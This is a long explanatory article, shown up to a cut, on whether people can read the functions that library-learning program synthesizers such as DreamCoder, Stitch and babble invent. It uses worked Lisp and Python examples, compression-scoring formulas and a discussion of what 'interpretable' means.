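# Can people read the abstractions that program-synthesis and library-learning systems invent?

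## What is library learning, and what does it mean to read a program?

Library learning is a technique in program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. The specification is often a handful of example inputs paired with the correct outputs. A library-learning system works through a batch of such problems, finds code that recurs in its solutions, and turns that code into new functions it can use on harder problems. The best-known system is DreamCoder, which a group working mostly at MIT introduced in 2020. Stitch, from an overlapping group, only extracts functions, but in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) measured it as three to four orders of magnitude faster at this than DreamCoder's own algorithm. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) discusses both systems as models of how people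 form abstractions, and *Twitch* (2026) describes running Stitch over the proofs of an automated theorem prover.

These systems produce code, so the researchers who build them often call the results interpretable. Whether a person can read that code is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "read" means.

Many people have used program synthesis without knowing it through FlashFill, an Excel feature developed by Microsoft researchers that fills in a spreadsheet column from an example or two. Ellis, Morales and colleagues (2018) give an example of this kind of task in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*. Shown that "Jane Morris Goodall" becomes "J. M. Goodall", a person guesses that "Richard Erskine Leakey" becomes "R. E. Leakey", and a synthesis system has to find a program that makes the same guess. Examples alone never single out one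 program. As Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out in *LILO*, a lookup table that stores the examples fits them perfectly but is useless for anything else. Synthesis systems therefore prefer programs with a short description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the program down.

The search also needs a language to search in. FlashFill works quickly because it uses a domain-specific language, or DSL, a small programming language made for one kind of task. Its building blocks, called primitives, include joining strings and splitting them at a character. Grand and colleagues note that a missing primitive can make a task unsolvable, and that unnecessary ones can make the search far too long. Library learning automates part of the choice of primitives. The designer supplies a modest set, and the system adds to it.

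### Doubling a list

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021, conference version) works through a small case. The task has two examples, in which `[1 2 3]` should give `[2 4 6]` and `[4 3 4]` should give `[8 6 8]`. The system starts with basic tools for handling lists. `nil` is the empty list, and `nil?` tests for it. `car` returns the first element of a list and `cdr` returns everything after it; both names come from the 1950s programming language Lisp. `cons` puts an element on the front of a list. The system also has `if`, some arithmetic, and `Y`, which lets a function call itself.

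With these, the system finds a program that doubles every element. Here it is with plainer variable names than the original:

```
(Y (λ (again xs)
     (if (nil? xs)
         nil
         (cons (+ (car xs) (car xs))
               (again (cdr xs))))))
```

The operator always comes first, so `(+ 2 3)` means 2 + 3. The Greek letter λ (lambda) starts a function with no name, and the words in the brackets after it are the function's inputs. So the program returns an empty list if the list is empty. Otherwise, it adds the first element to itself and puts the result in front of what the same function returns for the remaining elements.

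On a second task, subtracting one from every element, the system finds nearly the same program. Only the piece in the middle differs, with `(- (car xs) 1)` where the doubling program has `(+ (car xs) (car xs))`. A programmer would notice the shared skeleton quickly. A machine that looks for identical chunks of text does less well, because the difference sits in the middle of the skeleton and breaks it up. DreamCoder gets round this by considering refactorings, rewritten versions of a program that compute the same thing, of which this example has about 10^14. One of them pulls the skeleton out as a function in its own right, with the operation to perform on each element as an input. Programmers have long known this function as `map`. DreamCoder did not have it at the start of this exercise. It is an invented function, one that the system defined for itself, and the two solutions shrink to:

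```
(map (λ (z) (+ z z)))
(map (λ (z) (- z 1)))
```

Counting symbols shows why the system keeps `map`. Not counting the λs and their lists of inputs, the two original programs have 14 and 13 symbols, 27 in total. The definition of `map` has 12 and each of the new programs has 4, for a total of 20. DreamCoder's score uses probabilities rather than symbol counts, but it similarly favors adding a function when the programs that use it get shorter by more, in total, than the definition adds. No part of the score measures whether people can read the function.

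The library is all the functions the system can use at a given moment, both primitives and inventions. After this step it contains `map`, which later inventions can call.

`map` is an easy example because people had already named it. Bowers and colleagues give a more typical one, in which three small arithmetic programs each contain 3 added to a product of two things. Stitch extracts this pattern as `fn0`, whose body is `(+ 3 (* α β))`, where α and β stand for the two things being multiplied. Stitch scores a function roughly by multiplying its size by the number of places that can use it, and `fn0` scores highest. The function is easy to follow, but there is no word for "three plus a product", and the label `fn0` doesn't describe it.

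### The notation on the page

The systems mostly don't use variable names. They write their programs in lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, and refer to each input by a number. `$0` means the input of the nearest enclosing λ, `$1` the input of the next λ out, and so on. Bowers and colleagues illustrate the rule by turning λx.λy.(x y) into λ.λ.($1 $0). Two programs that differ only in their variable names become the same text, so a search for repeated code can match them directly.

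For people the effect is less happy. Written out in full with numbered variables, the doubling program is

```
(λ (map (λ (+ $0 $0)) $0))
```

and in plain Python it is

```python
lambda xs: [z + z for z in xs]
```

The first two `$0`s are inside the inner λ and refer to the element `z`. The last one is outside it and refers to the whole list `xs`. The reader has to count brackets to tell which one a `$0` refers to.

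Real inventions are harder. Grand and colleagues connected Stitch to a language model, which searched for programs and also wrote documentation, and among the functions that Stitch produced for a text-editing domain were `fn_42` and `fn_43`. The label `fn_42` stands for `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`, a pattern that matches any vowel. The definition of `fn_43`, with `""` for the empty string, is:

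```
(λ (λ (λ (flatten (map (λ (if (match $1 $0) $2 $0)) (split "" $2))))))
```

Four λs are in play. The outer three take a text, a replacement and a pattern, in that order, and the inner one takes a single character of the text. Inside the inner λ, `$0` is the character, `$1` the pattern and `$2` the replacement. Outside it all the numbers shift by one, so the final `$2` is the text. A Python version, assuming a helper called `matches`, would be:

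```python
def fn_43(text, new, old):
    return "".join(new if matches(old, c) else c for c in text)
```

`fn_43` replaces every character that fits a given pattern, so the call `(fn_43 $0 's' fn_42)` turns every vowel in a word into an "s". A reader can't tell this by looking at the call.

### Three things "interpretable" can mean

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature and found that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant. He concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined and criticizes people for treating it as one property. For learned programs, it helps to distinguish between readability, predictability and understanding.

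Readability is how easily a person can follow a program's text, including what each symbol refers to and what each call returns. It depends on how the code is written, not on the function it computes. The `Y` and `map` versions of the doubling program give the same output for every list of numbers, but the `map` version is much easier to read. Readability also depends on the reader, since a professional Lisp programmer will have less trouble with `cdr`. Lipton's "decomposability" is a similar idea. It requires that every input, parameter and calculation in a model have an intuitive explanation.

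Reading a program can also mean predicting its output for an input one has not seen, and a program's predictability is how well people do this. Lipton's related notion of "simulatability" requires that a person be able to take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Predictability is the easiest of the three senses to test in an experiment. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) showed people mathematical formulas with multiple-choice questions about the output and measured the rate of correct answers. It separately scored questions about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. It also notes that there is no standard protocol. An earlier study of linear models instead measured how far people's estimates were from the true output, so results from different studies are hard to compare directly.

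Understanding means knowing why the program works, and hence when it will stop working. Lipton retells a case that shows how different this can be from the other two. A model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. If the model were written as a program with a line that subtracts points for asthma, anyone could read the line and work out the score. But no one could tell from the code that the line fits the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat first would give those patients less of the care that had kept them alive.

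People can follow some programs without being able to predict their results. One rule halves a whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. A child can follow the rule, but hardly anyone would foresee that starting from 27 takes 111 steps. Other programs are hard to follow even though their output is easy to predict. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes its printed program for sorting a list, which makes 32 function calls, as "long and cryptic". A person who is told that it sorts can predict its output for any list without following the code.

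### The claim that learned code is readable by nature

Written in primitives alone, that sorting program takes 32 calls. With the library that DreamCoder had built after six rounds of learning, the same solution takes five, and Ellis and colleagues say that it reads naturally as taking the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They also argue more generally that a learned library has layers, as a deep neural network does, but each layer is symbolic code built on the layers before it, which makes the representations "naturally interpretable and explainable by humans". On this view, the library is readable because of its form, and nobody has to make it readable afterwards.

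People hope that learned programs will be readable because programs come in discrete pieces. A reader can take out a function, run it on any input, check the answer and change the function if the answer is wrong. This is much harder with a neural network, which keeps what it has learned in a large array of numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, and doing the arithmetic by hand would take more than a lifetime for a large network. Ellis and colleagues add that programs include the notations scientists and engineers already use for their models, so people and machines can share them. DreamCoder does contain a neural network, which suggests where to search, but a reader can ignore it and check whether a program reproduces the examples by running it.

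The 2020 paper's evidence for the claim is its authors' own inspection of what the system built. They found drawing routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and block-building routines for arches and staircases. These are real successes, and the system had no such concepts at the start. But the authors knew the domains and the notation, chose which functions to show, and supplied much of the English. In the 2018 paper on DreamCoder's predecessor, Ellis, Morales and colleagues printed functions the system had invented under labels like `f1`, next to glosses they had written themselves, such as "Maximum element in list". By 2021 Ellis and colleagues had also found drawing routines that "may be less interpretable", which they called "s-curve" and "arc", although these were useful to the system for many pictures.

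Grand and colleagues, who include DreamCoder co-author Joshua Tenenbaum, wrote more bluntly that DreamCoder's libraries "are not necessarily interpretable" and that deciphering them takes both domain expertise and knowledge of lambda calculus.

Lipton's paper, which predates DreamCoder, argued that no type of model is interpretable in itself, because even a linear model, rule list or decision tree can grow until it is harder to understand than a compact neural network. He also distinguished the size of a whole model from the amount of computation behind one prediction. The two can differ widely for a learned library. The sorting program is five calls long, but one function it calls, which finds the nth largest element, sits four layers deep in the library. A reader who trusts that function has only five calls to read, while checking it also requires reading the layers beneath it.

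## How do Bayesian program learning and wake-sleep systems build their libraries?

*Human-Level Concept Learning Through Probabilistic Program Induction*, published in 2015 by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, describes a model of handwriting called Bayesian program learning. Given one image of an unfamiliar letter, the model infers a small program that could have drawn it. The program draws roughly as a person with a pen would. It sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from shorter pen movements, and places each new stroke relative to earlier ones, for instance starting at the end of one or partway along it. It also adds random variation, so running it twice gives two slightly different copies of the letter. The model is called Bayesian because it chooses among possible programs by weighing how plausible each one was before the image is considered against how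 well it accounts for the image.

The three researchers wrote the outline. They decided that letters consist of strokes and strokes of pen movements, and they supplied the short list of ways in which strokes can attach to each other. The model filled in the outline from drawings of characters in many alphabets, learning which pen movements are common, which tend to follow which, how many strokes a letter usually has, and how much people's drawings vary. This division keeps the learned programs legible. The pen movements have no names, but a reader can tell what role each one plays because people defined the roles beforehand. It also limits the model to describing things made of strokes.

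Grand and colleagues list this model among library-learning methods, although its library only fills slots that people laid out. DreamCoder leaves much more open. Its designers choose the primitives and the practice problems, but nobody decides in advance what kinds of function should come between the primitives and the finished solutions. In 2021, Ellis and colleagues advised choosing practice problems from one consistent domain, ranging from easy to hard, so that functions learned on the easy ones help with the hard ones.

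DreamCoder builds its library by repeating a cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of problems. In the abstraction phase, it looks for code that the solutions share and adds it to the library as new functions. In the dreaming phase, it trains the neural network that guides the next search. The last two phases happen offline and are the "sleep" in wake-sleep learning.

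### Waking: the search for programs

Ellis and colleagues state the goal of the wake phase as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

```
ρ_x = the program ρ that maximizes P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L]
```

Here x is a task, ρ is a program, and L is the library. P[x|ρ] is the probability of the task's data given the program. For tasks that consist of input-output examples, it is 1 if the program gets every example right and 0 otherwise. P[ρ|L] is the probability of producing the program by combining library functions at random. Each extra call multiplies this probability by a number below 1, so long programs are improbable. The formula therefore selects roughly the shortest correct program that can be written with the current library.

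One task in the 2021 paper turns `[7 2 3]` into `[4 3 8]`, `[3 8]` into `[9 4]` and `[4 3 2]` into `[3 4 5]`. The program must reverse the list and add 1 to every element. DreamCoder's solution is `(map f1 (fold f2 nil x))`, where `f1` adds 1 to a number, `f2` puts an element at the far end of a list, and `fold` is a standard function that builds up a result as it works through a list. The system tries candidate programs in the order its neural network ranks them, runs each one on the examples, and keeps up to five of the best solutions for each task.

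The ranking matters because the number of candidate programs grows very fast with length. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of the search is roughly proportional to breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. If a solution takes 12 calls, with 20 functions to choose from for each, there are 20^12, or about 4 × 10^15, combinations. If five new functions shorten the solution to 4 calls, the number falls to 25^4, or 390,625. If the network then narrows the choice to 5 plausible functions at each step, only 625 combinations remain. A library is therefore worth having for the search alone, even if nobody reads it.

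### Abstraction: the search for functions

The abstraction phase keeps the solutions fixed and looks for a better library:

```
L = the library that maximizes P[L] × ∏ max P[x|ρ] × P[ρ|L]
```

The symbol ∏ means that the expression after it is multiplied over all the tasks. For each task, max selects the refactoring of the solution that gives the highest value. P[L] is the probability of the library itself, and it is lower the longer the library's functions are.

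The same goal is easier to grasp in bits. A probability of 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to get there, and multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits. Maximizing the product above is the same as minimizing this sum:

```
bits to write the library + bits to write the shortest refactoring of each solution
```

The system proposes pieces of the refactored solutions as new functions, computes the total description length for each enlarged library, keeps the best library, and repeats until no new function lowers the total.

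The refactorings are the hard part, because they are so numerous. They come from running a step of evaluation backwards. Run forwards, `((λ (x) (+ x x)) 5)` becomes `(+ 5 5)`, since 5 takes the place of x. Run backwards, `(+ 5 5)` could have come from that program or from three others, because each of the two 5s may or may not have been an x:

```
((λ (x) (+ x x)) 5)
((λ (x) (+ x 5)) 5)
((λ (x) (+ 5 x)) 5)
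((λ (x) (+ 5 5)) 5)
```

DreamCoder does not list these. It stores one tree with a choice at two places:

```
((λ (x) (+ {x or 5} {x or 5})) 5)
```

A structure like this is a version space, which represents a whole set of programs at once. Each additional two-way choice adds only a few nodes to the tree but doubles the number of programs it represents. Ten independent choices give 1,024 programs, and 47 give more than 10^14. DreamCoder needs far more nodes than that, partly because a choice in one part of a real refactoring often restricts the choices elsewhere. For the doubling and subtracting programs from which it extracted `map`, about a million nodes represent the roughly 10^14 refactorings. Ellis and colleagues report that building these nodes takes minutes, whereas listing and searching the programs one by one would take centuries.

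DreamCoder also borrows an idea from equivalence graphs, or e-graphs, which record that two pieces of code are interchangeable and store their common parts only once. For example, one backward step from `(* (+ 1 1) (+ 5 5))` can turn `(+ 1 1)` into `(double 1)` or `(+ 5 5)` into `(double 5)`, but not both. Because the graph records each equivalence separately, the system can combine them into `(* (double 1) (double 5))` without a second step. This helps a great deal in practice because the structure grows exponentially with the number of backward steps, which the researchers capped at three.

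DreamCoder finds the shortest member of the set without listing the whole set. It works through the tree recursively, takes the shorter option at every choice, and counts each library function as a single symbol. Which options are shortest depends on the library, so DreamCoder can compare candidate libraries by repeating this calculation for each one.

### What a new function has to save

Counting symbols instead of bits, as with `map`, gives a simple formula for the trade-off. Suppose a fragment of f symbols appears in n programs. A new function replaces each copy with a call of c symbols, and its definition adds d symbols to the library. The total saving is

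```
n × (f − c) − d
```

Suppose a 6-symbol fragment appears in 10 programs, and a system can replace it with a 2-symbol call to a function whose definition takes 7 symbols. This saves 10 × (6 − 2) − 7 = 33 symbols. If the fragment appears in only 2 programs, the saving is 2 × 4 − 7 = 1 symbol, and a system that goes by this count alone still accepts the function. With a single use, the result is −3 and the system rejects it.

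The two accepted cases are very different for a human reader. In the first, ten programs become shorter and the reader learns one definition. In the second, the reader has 11 symbols to read instead of 12, but some of those 11 are now in another part of the library, under a label like `f1`. Most programmers would not make the second change.

DreamCoder's actual score is a bit stricter than this. In the 2021 version, Ellis and colleagues subtract a fixed amount for every function in the library and put an adjustable weight on the size of the definitions, so users can make the system more selective. Bowers and colleagues note that DreamCoder also discards functions that are useful for only one task. These measures guard against overfitting, where the library is tailored too closely to the training problems.

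The score ignores readability. P[x|ρ] favors correct programs, P[ρ|L] favors short programs, and P[L] favors short definitions. Renaming every function in the library at random would make it much harder to read but leave the score unchanged. In their account of the `map` example, Ellis and colleagues describe the new solutions as "shorter and more interpretable". The two often go together, since programmers also move repeated code into functions, and a function that fits many tasks has a fair chance of matching an idea that people already have. But interpretability is only a side effect of compression, and the score can't distinguish `map` from a function that saves the same number of bits by packaging "three plus a product".

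### Dreaming: training the guide

The remaining phase trains the neural network, which the researchers write as Q:

```
train Q(ρ|x) to approximate P[ρ|x, L]
```

Given a task, the network should assign high probability to the programs that are the best solutions written with the current library. DreamCoder typically gets only 100 to 200 training tasks, too few to train a large network, so it makes more. It assembles a random program from the library, runs it on inputs borrowed from the training tasks, and treats the resulting inputs and outputs as a new problem, which Ellis and colleagues call a fantasy. Half of the training data is fantasies and half is replays, which are real tasks that the system solved while awake.

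An older wake-sleep method would train the network to recover the random program that generated the problem. DreamCoder instead searches for the most probable program that solves the problem and trains the network on that. Random programs tend to be clumsy, so the two can differ. If a random program adds 0 to a number and then adds 1, the most probable solution just adds 1, and the network learns this simpler version.

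Ellis and colleagues tested this on small sums of zeros and ones, sampling 500 programs from networks trained in different ways. With the older objective and a network that predicts each function without regard to its neighbors, additions of zero occurred at a rate of 37.4%, and 63.0% of the sums were grouped to the right, as in `(+ 1 (+ 1 1))`. With DreamCoder's objective and a network that considers which function the code sits inside, the figures were 2.5% and 97.9%. Other runs settled on grouping to the left. In effect, the system learns a consistent coding style, which the researchers wanted because the search then doesn't have to try many versions of the same program. Readers probably benefit too, since code is easier to follow when the same operation always looks the same.

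Both sleep phases contribute a lot to what DreamCoder can solve. On picture-drawing and tower-building problems, the full system solved nearly all the test problems, while versions without the network or without library learning never got past 60%. On text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, Ellis and colleagues report that it solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. These results are good evidence that the invented functions are useful to the system, but they don't measure whether the functions are useful to people.

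### Stitch: writing the function from the top down

DreamCoder needs a lot of computation. It took about a year of total processor time to run the experiment that began with little more than the Lisp primitives of 1959 and ended with a library that included `map`. The abstraction phase scales especially poorly to longer programs, because it has to build a version space for each program before it can search for parts they share.

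Stitch skips most of that work and constructs the new function directly. It starts with an empty function, written `??`, and fills it in a piece at a time. In the small arithmetic example that yields `fn0`, one intermediate stage is `(+ 3 ??)`, meaning "3 plus something still to be decided". This unfinished function fits four places in the three programs. Filling the hole with a product gives `(+ 3 (* α β))`, which fits only three. Filling a hole makes a function more specific, so it never increases the number of places where the function fits.

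Bowers and colleagues use this fact to discard most of the possibilities without examining them, a technique known as branch and bound. Stitch adds up the sizes of all the pieces of code that a half-written function currently fits. No finished version can save more than this total, because it can at most shrink those pieces to nothing. Suppose the best function so far saves 33 symbols, as in the example above, and a half-written one fits four pieces of 8 symbols each. The half-written one can save at most 32, so Stitch drops it and every function that could be built from it. This doesn't discard the best function, though a related shortcut can in rare cases lead to a slightly worse one. The researchers never saw that happen in their preliminary tests.

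Stitch ran much faster than DreamCoder's algorithm and used about a hundredth of the memory. On eight collections of drawing programs that were too large for DreamCoder's algorithm to finish, Stitch took 0.19 to 60 seconds and shrank programs it had not learned from by average factors of 2.55 to 11.57. Bowers and colleagues judged library quality by compression alone, and by that measure Stitch usually matched or beat DreamCoder.

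Their search places no strict conditions on the function that rates candidates, though, so a designer could subtract points for, say, having too many inputs. The upper bounds used for pruning would still hold, because a penalty can only lower a score. There is therefore no obvious technical obstacle to including readability in the objective, but it is hard to decide what the penalty should measure.

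Stitch matches text, so it can't detect that `(* 2 8)` and `(* 7 2)` both double a number when the 2 is in a different position. It would also miss `map` in programs where the shared part isn't visible as written. Bowers and colleagues showed that running a little DreamCoder-style refactoring first lets Stitch learn many such functions in less than 2% of the computing time of the full refactoring approach.

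### babble: equations as an extra input

*babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same weakness by letting the user supply equations that are true in the domain, such as X + Y = Y + X. It uses an e-graph to hold all the versions of the programs that the equations allow, and looks for shared code among them. DreamCoder can't use equations like this one because its refactorings only move code in and out of functions.

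Their main example is a set of three drawings made of polygons. One contains a hexagon of size 1 and another contains an octagon of size 2. In a simplified version of the drawing language, a person would write the two shapes as

```
repRot(side(6), 6, 2π/6)
scale(repRot(side(8), 8, 2π/8), 2)
```

`side(6)` draws one side of a hexagon, `repRot` repeats it six times with a sixth of a full turn between copies, and `scale` enlarges the result. The hexagon is already the right size and has no `scale`, so the two lines don't match. The user adds the equation that any figure equals itself scaled by 1. This gives the hexagon an equivalent form that begins with `scale` and ends with 1, so babble can compare the two shapes piece by piece.

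The comparison is called anti-unification. It keeps everything that the two expressions have in common and puts a blank wherever they differ. The first difference is 6 against 8, which becomes X. The same pair turns up twice more and becomes X each time. The last difference is 1 against 2, which becomes Y. The result is

```
scale(repRot(side(X), X, 2π/X), Y)
```

This function draws a regular polygon with X sides and size Y. It is about as clear as an invented function gets, although babble still labels it `f0`. Anti-unification always gives the most specific pattern that fits both examples. Cao and colleagues consider only patterns that appear at least twice, because a function used once can't save enough code to offset its definition.

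The programs for the three drawings originally total 208 nodes (a measure similar to the symbols above), and learning `f0` reduces this to 72, including the definition. But the original programs contain pointless steps that scale a figure by 1, which a person writing by hand would leave out. When Cao and colleagues removed these steps, the programs shrank to 196 nodes, but a method that only matches text then did worse. It learned a polygon function with no size parameter, and its total was 81 nodes. With the equation, babble still reached 72.

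Cao and colleagues suspect that the pointless steps are there because a computer generated the drawings from functions that people had designed, such as "scaled polygon". If so, a text-matching learner that finds the scaled polygon is partly recovering a function that a person had already put into the data. Stitch's eight collections of drawing programs come from the same source, so its results on them may overstate how well it would do on code written by people.

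On DreamCoder's own benchmarks, babble compressed programs better than DreamCoder and was orders of magnitude faster. Cao and colleagues also argue that its functions match human intuition, based on their own discussion of selected functions. The equations are a likely reason, since people use them to tell the system which differences don't matter. Relying on people in this way moves babble slightly back toward the 2015 handwriting model, where people supplied much more of the structure.

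### Library learners in 2026

More recent systems keep the compression objective but change other parts of the method. Grand and colleagues' LILO adds a language model to the search for programs. It can also run Stitch from the original primitives in every round, which lets it discard poor functions it invented early on.

Chu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, apply a search modeled on Stitch to analog computer chips. Engineers draw the layouts of these chips largely by hand, as thousands of shapes on many layers. ReLay first works out a Python program that redraws an existing layout exactly. It then uses an e-graph to fold repeated shapes into loops, and looks through all the programs for calls that could become shared functions. Its formula for the value of a function is

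```
n × (f − c) − d − 2p
```

The first part is the same as in the worked example, and p is the number of programs that use the function. Each of them needs a line to import it, which adds two symbols. The 6-symbol fragment is now worth 40 − 7 − 20 = 13 in ten programs. In two programs its value falls from 1 to 8 − 7 − 4 = −3, so ReLay would reject it in that case.

Chu and colleagues also set two limits explicitly "for readability". A function may have at most eight inputs, and at least three programs from three independent design groups must use it. The second limit is meant to ensure that the library records shared practice rather than one team's habits. Both limits filter the candidates, but the score that ranks the remaining functions still counts only symbols.

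The resulting functions carry over to new designs. In layouts that ReLay had not learned from, they accounted for 53% to 66% of the calls that build the layout, and without them the programs were 70% longer. Chu and colleagues then gave the library to four language models and asked for new layouts that pass the standard checks. The smallest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, completed 58% of the tasks with the library and 5% when it had to write the shapes directly. The three stronger models completed about as many tasks either way, but the library cut their cost per completed task by 64% to 77%. No chip designers read the code in these experiments, so the evidence that the functions are usable comes entirely from language models, which also had documentation and a starter example.

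## Why do invented functions become nested and hard to read?

An invented function can call other invented functions, so each round of learning may add another layer between a finished program and the primitives. DreamCoder's sorting program has several such layers. Ellis and colleagues collected 218 problems about lists of numbers and trained the system on half of them, and it invented about 20 functions. One was `filter`, which keeps the elements of a list that pass some test. DreamCoder used `filter` to define a function that finds the largest element, then used that function to define one that finds the nth largest, which it used to sort.

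### Unfolding the sorting program

The Python code below builds a sorting function along the same chain. It is a reconstruction meant to show the structure, so DreamCoder's own definitions may differ in detail.

```python
def filter_list(test, xs):
    return [x for x in xs if test(x)]

def largest(xs):
    return filter_list(lambda x: filter_list(lambda y: y > x, xs) == [], xs)[0]

def nth_largest(n, xs):
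    if n == 1:
        return largest(xs)
    smaller = filter_list(lambda x: x < largest(xs), xs)
    return nth_largest(n - 1, smaller)

def sort(xs):
    return [nth_largest(n, xs) for n in range(1, len(xs) + 1)]
```

`largest` keeps the elements that no other element exceeds and returns the first of them. `nth_largest` returns the largest element if n is 1. Otherwise, it removes the largest element and returns the (n − 1)th largest of the rest. `sort` collects the results for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Given `[3 1 2]`, it takes 3, then 2, then 1.

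The last line makes sense at once because `nth_largest` is a good name. With the kind of labels these systems print, the line might be `[f3(n, xs) for n in range(1, len(xs) + 1)]`. To understand it, a reader has to read the definition of `f3` and then the definitions of `f2` and `f1`, which `f3` calls.

Even with good names, a reader can't learn everything about the program from its top line. Taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 gives a list in descending order, but most people expect "sort" to mean ascending. The reconstruction also has a bug that readers can't see in the top line. Given `[3 3 1]`, `nth_largest` removes both 3s at once, so the second element comes out as 1 and the search for a third fails with an error. To find out whether DreamCoder's own program handles repeated numbers properly, a reader would have to check its definitions or run it.

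### Why the search favors depth

The score that selects new functions counts a call to any library function as one symbol, however many layers lie beneath it. A made-up example shows how much a system can gain from this. Suppose it has addition but not multiplication, and invents four functions:

```
f1(x) = (+ x x)
f2(x) = (f1 (f1 x))
f3(x) = (f2 (f2 x))
f4(x) = (f3 (f3 x))
```

Each definition has three symbols, so the four together have 12. `f4` multiplies a number by 256. Written with addition alone, it is a sum of 256 copies of x, which takes 511 symbols. Nesting the definitions saves the system many symbols, but a reader who sees `(f4 7)` has to read all four to work out that the answer is 1,792.

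Layers also let the search find longer programs. DreamCoder found its five-call sorting program in under ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the same program written in primitives, which takes 32 calls, would take more than 10^72 years.

They also compared the depth of the library with the system's performance on test problems after each cycle of each run. Deeper libraries went with more solved problems, with a correlation of r = 0.79, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of functions in the library had a similar but weaker relationship with performance. Runs that used the neural network to guide the search also ended with deeper libraries than runs without it.

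This correlation doesn't show how much depth itself contributes. Within a run, the library tends to deepen as the system solves more problems, which could happen even if depth did nothing. The versions without library learning did much worse on several kinds of problem, but they lacked the whole library, not just its upper layers. Depth probably does help, since it makes programs shorter. The versions of DreamCoder that solved the most problems also tended to have the most layers for a person to read.

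Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of DreamCoder that build a shallower library by storing every complete solution as a new function, without compression. Such a library should be easy to label, because each function does something that a person had already posed as a problem, such as doubling every element. In the 2021 version of the paper, DreamCoder solved at least as many problems in every domain as any competitor, including these memorizing versions.

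### Starting from the Lisp of 1959

The experiment that started from the Lisp primitives of 1959 shows how tangled a program can look without its library. Ellis and colleagues gave the system the same primitives as in the doubling example, plus the tests `=` and `>`, and 20 tasks like the exercises in an introductory programming course. They left out the neural network because it would have learned little from so few problems.

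The system solved all 20 tasks and invented 11 functions. It first invented `fold`, then its reverse, `unfold`, which produces a list from a starting value. It defined all its other recursive functions in terms of these two, a style that programmers call origami programming.

One of the tasks subtracts one list from another, so that `[1 8 2]` and `[0 5 1]` give `[1 3 1]`. Expanded into the starting primitives, with the variables renamed and the code laid out over several lines, the solution is:

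```
(λ (A B)
  (Y (Y 0 (λ (r i)
            (if (= i (Y A (λ (s t)
                            (if (nil? t) 0 (+ 1 (s (cdr t)))))))
                nil
                (cons i (r (+ i 1))))))
     (λ (m k)
       (if (nil? k)
           nil
           (cons
             (- (car (Y (Y 0 (λ (r i)
                               (if (= i (car k)) nil (cons i (r (+ i 1))))))
                        (λ (s t) (if (nil? t) A (cdr (s (cdr t)))))))
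                (car (Y (Y 0 (λ (r i)
                               (if (= i (car k)) nil (cons i (r (+ i 1))))))
                        (λ (s t) (if (nil? t) B (cdr (s (cdr t))))))))
             (m (cdr k)))))))
```

In this version, `Y` takes a starting value first and the function that calls itself second. Not counting the λs and their inputs, the program has 81 symbols. With functions that the system invented during the run, the same steps fit into 11:

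```
(map (λ (i) (- (index i A) (index i B))) (range (length A)))
```

For each position i, this subtracts the element of B from the element of A. The long version is hard to read partly because the code that counts up from 0 occurs three times and the code that fetches an element occurs twice, and a reader has to compare the copies symbol by symbol to notice that they match. The library removes this difficulty.

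A different difficulty appears when a reader wants to check `index`. The expanded program shows how it works. To fetch the element at position n, it builds the list of numbers from 0 to n − 1, removes one element from the front of the target list for each number, and takes the first element that remains. The list of numbers comes from `range`, which the researchers print as `(count_to + 0)`. In plainer variable names, `count_to` is:

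```
count_to(step, start, end) =
  (unfold start (λ (u) (step u 1)) (λ (z) z) (= end))
```

This begins at `start`, gets each new value by applying `step` to the current value and 1, puts the values into a list unchanged, and stops at `end`. To check `index` fully, a reader has to read the definitions of `range`, `count_to` and `unfold`, and also `fold` for the part that removes elements. Python programmers write the same operation as `xs[n]`. Programmers wouldn't normally write it this way by hand, but the definition is short for a system that already has `range` and `fold`.

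### What makes the code hard to follow

Depth is only one of several reasons these examples are hard to read. The most obvious is that the functions lack descriptive names. Grand and colleagues found that a language model got worse at solving tasks when they gave it Stitch's functions under labels like `fn_42`. They suspected that the labels acted like code obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that others can't follow it. To fix this, they had a language model write names and descriptions for the functions.

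Chained definitions make missing names worse, because a reader who opens one unlabeled function finds others inside. Among the functions that Grand and colleagues show is `fn_51`. With Stitch's labels put back in place of the names they added, its definition is:

```
(λ (λ (λ (fn_47 $0 (fn_44 $0 $1 $2) (not fn_42)))))
```

The function replaces a consonant at the start of a text. A reader who remembers that `fn_42` matches a vowel can guess that `(not fn_42)` has to do with consonants, but can't understand the rest of the definition without looking up `fn_44` and `fn_47`.

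Functions that take other functions as inputs are hard to read even when they have names. For example, `count_to` counts up if its first input is `+` and down if it is `-`, so a reader can't tell from the definition alone which way a given call will count. In the drawing experiments, DreamCoder invented a function for radial symmetry that takes an entire drawing program as input, so a reader has to understand both the function and that program to picture the result.

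This generality helps the search a lot. On the Lisp tasks, Ellis and colleagues also ran their earlier system from 2018, which extracts functions in a simpler way. It invented 14 functions to DreamCoder's 11, but they were less general, and it failed on the harder tasks that combine two lists element by element. More general functions are also more abstract, however. `fold` can express any of the usual list operations, and for that reason many beginners find it harder than a function that just adds up a list.

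Another difficulty is that the system cuts functions out where code repeats, which need not be where an idea ends. The Lisp library contains a function labeled `unfold_list`:

```
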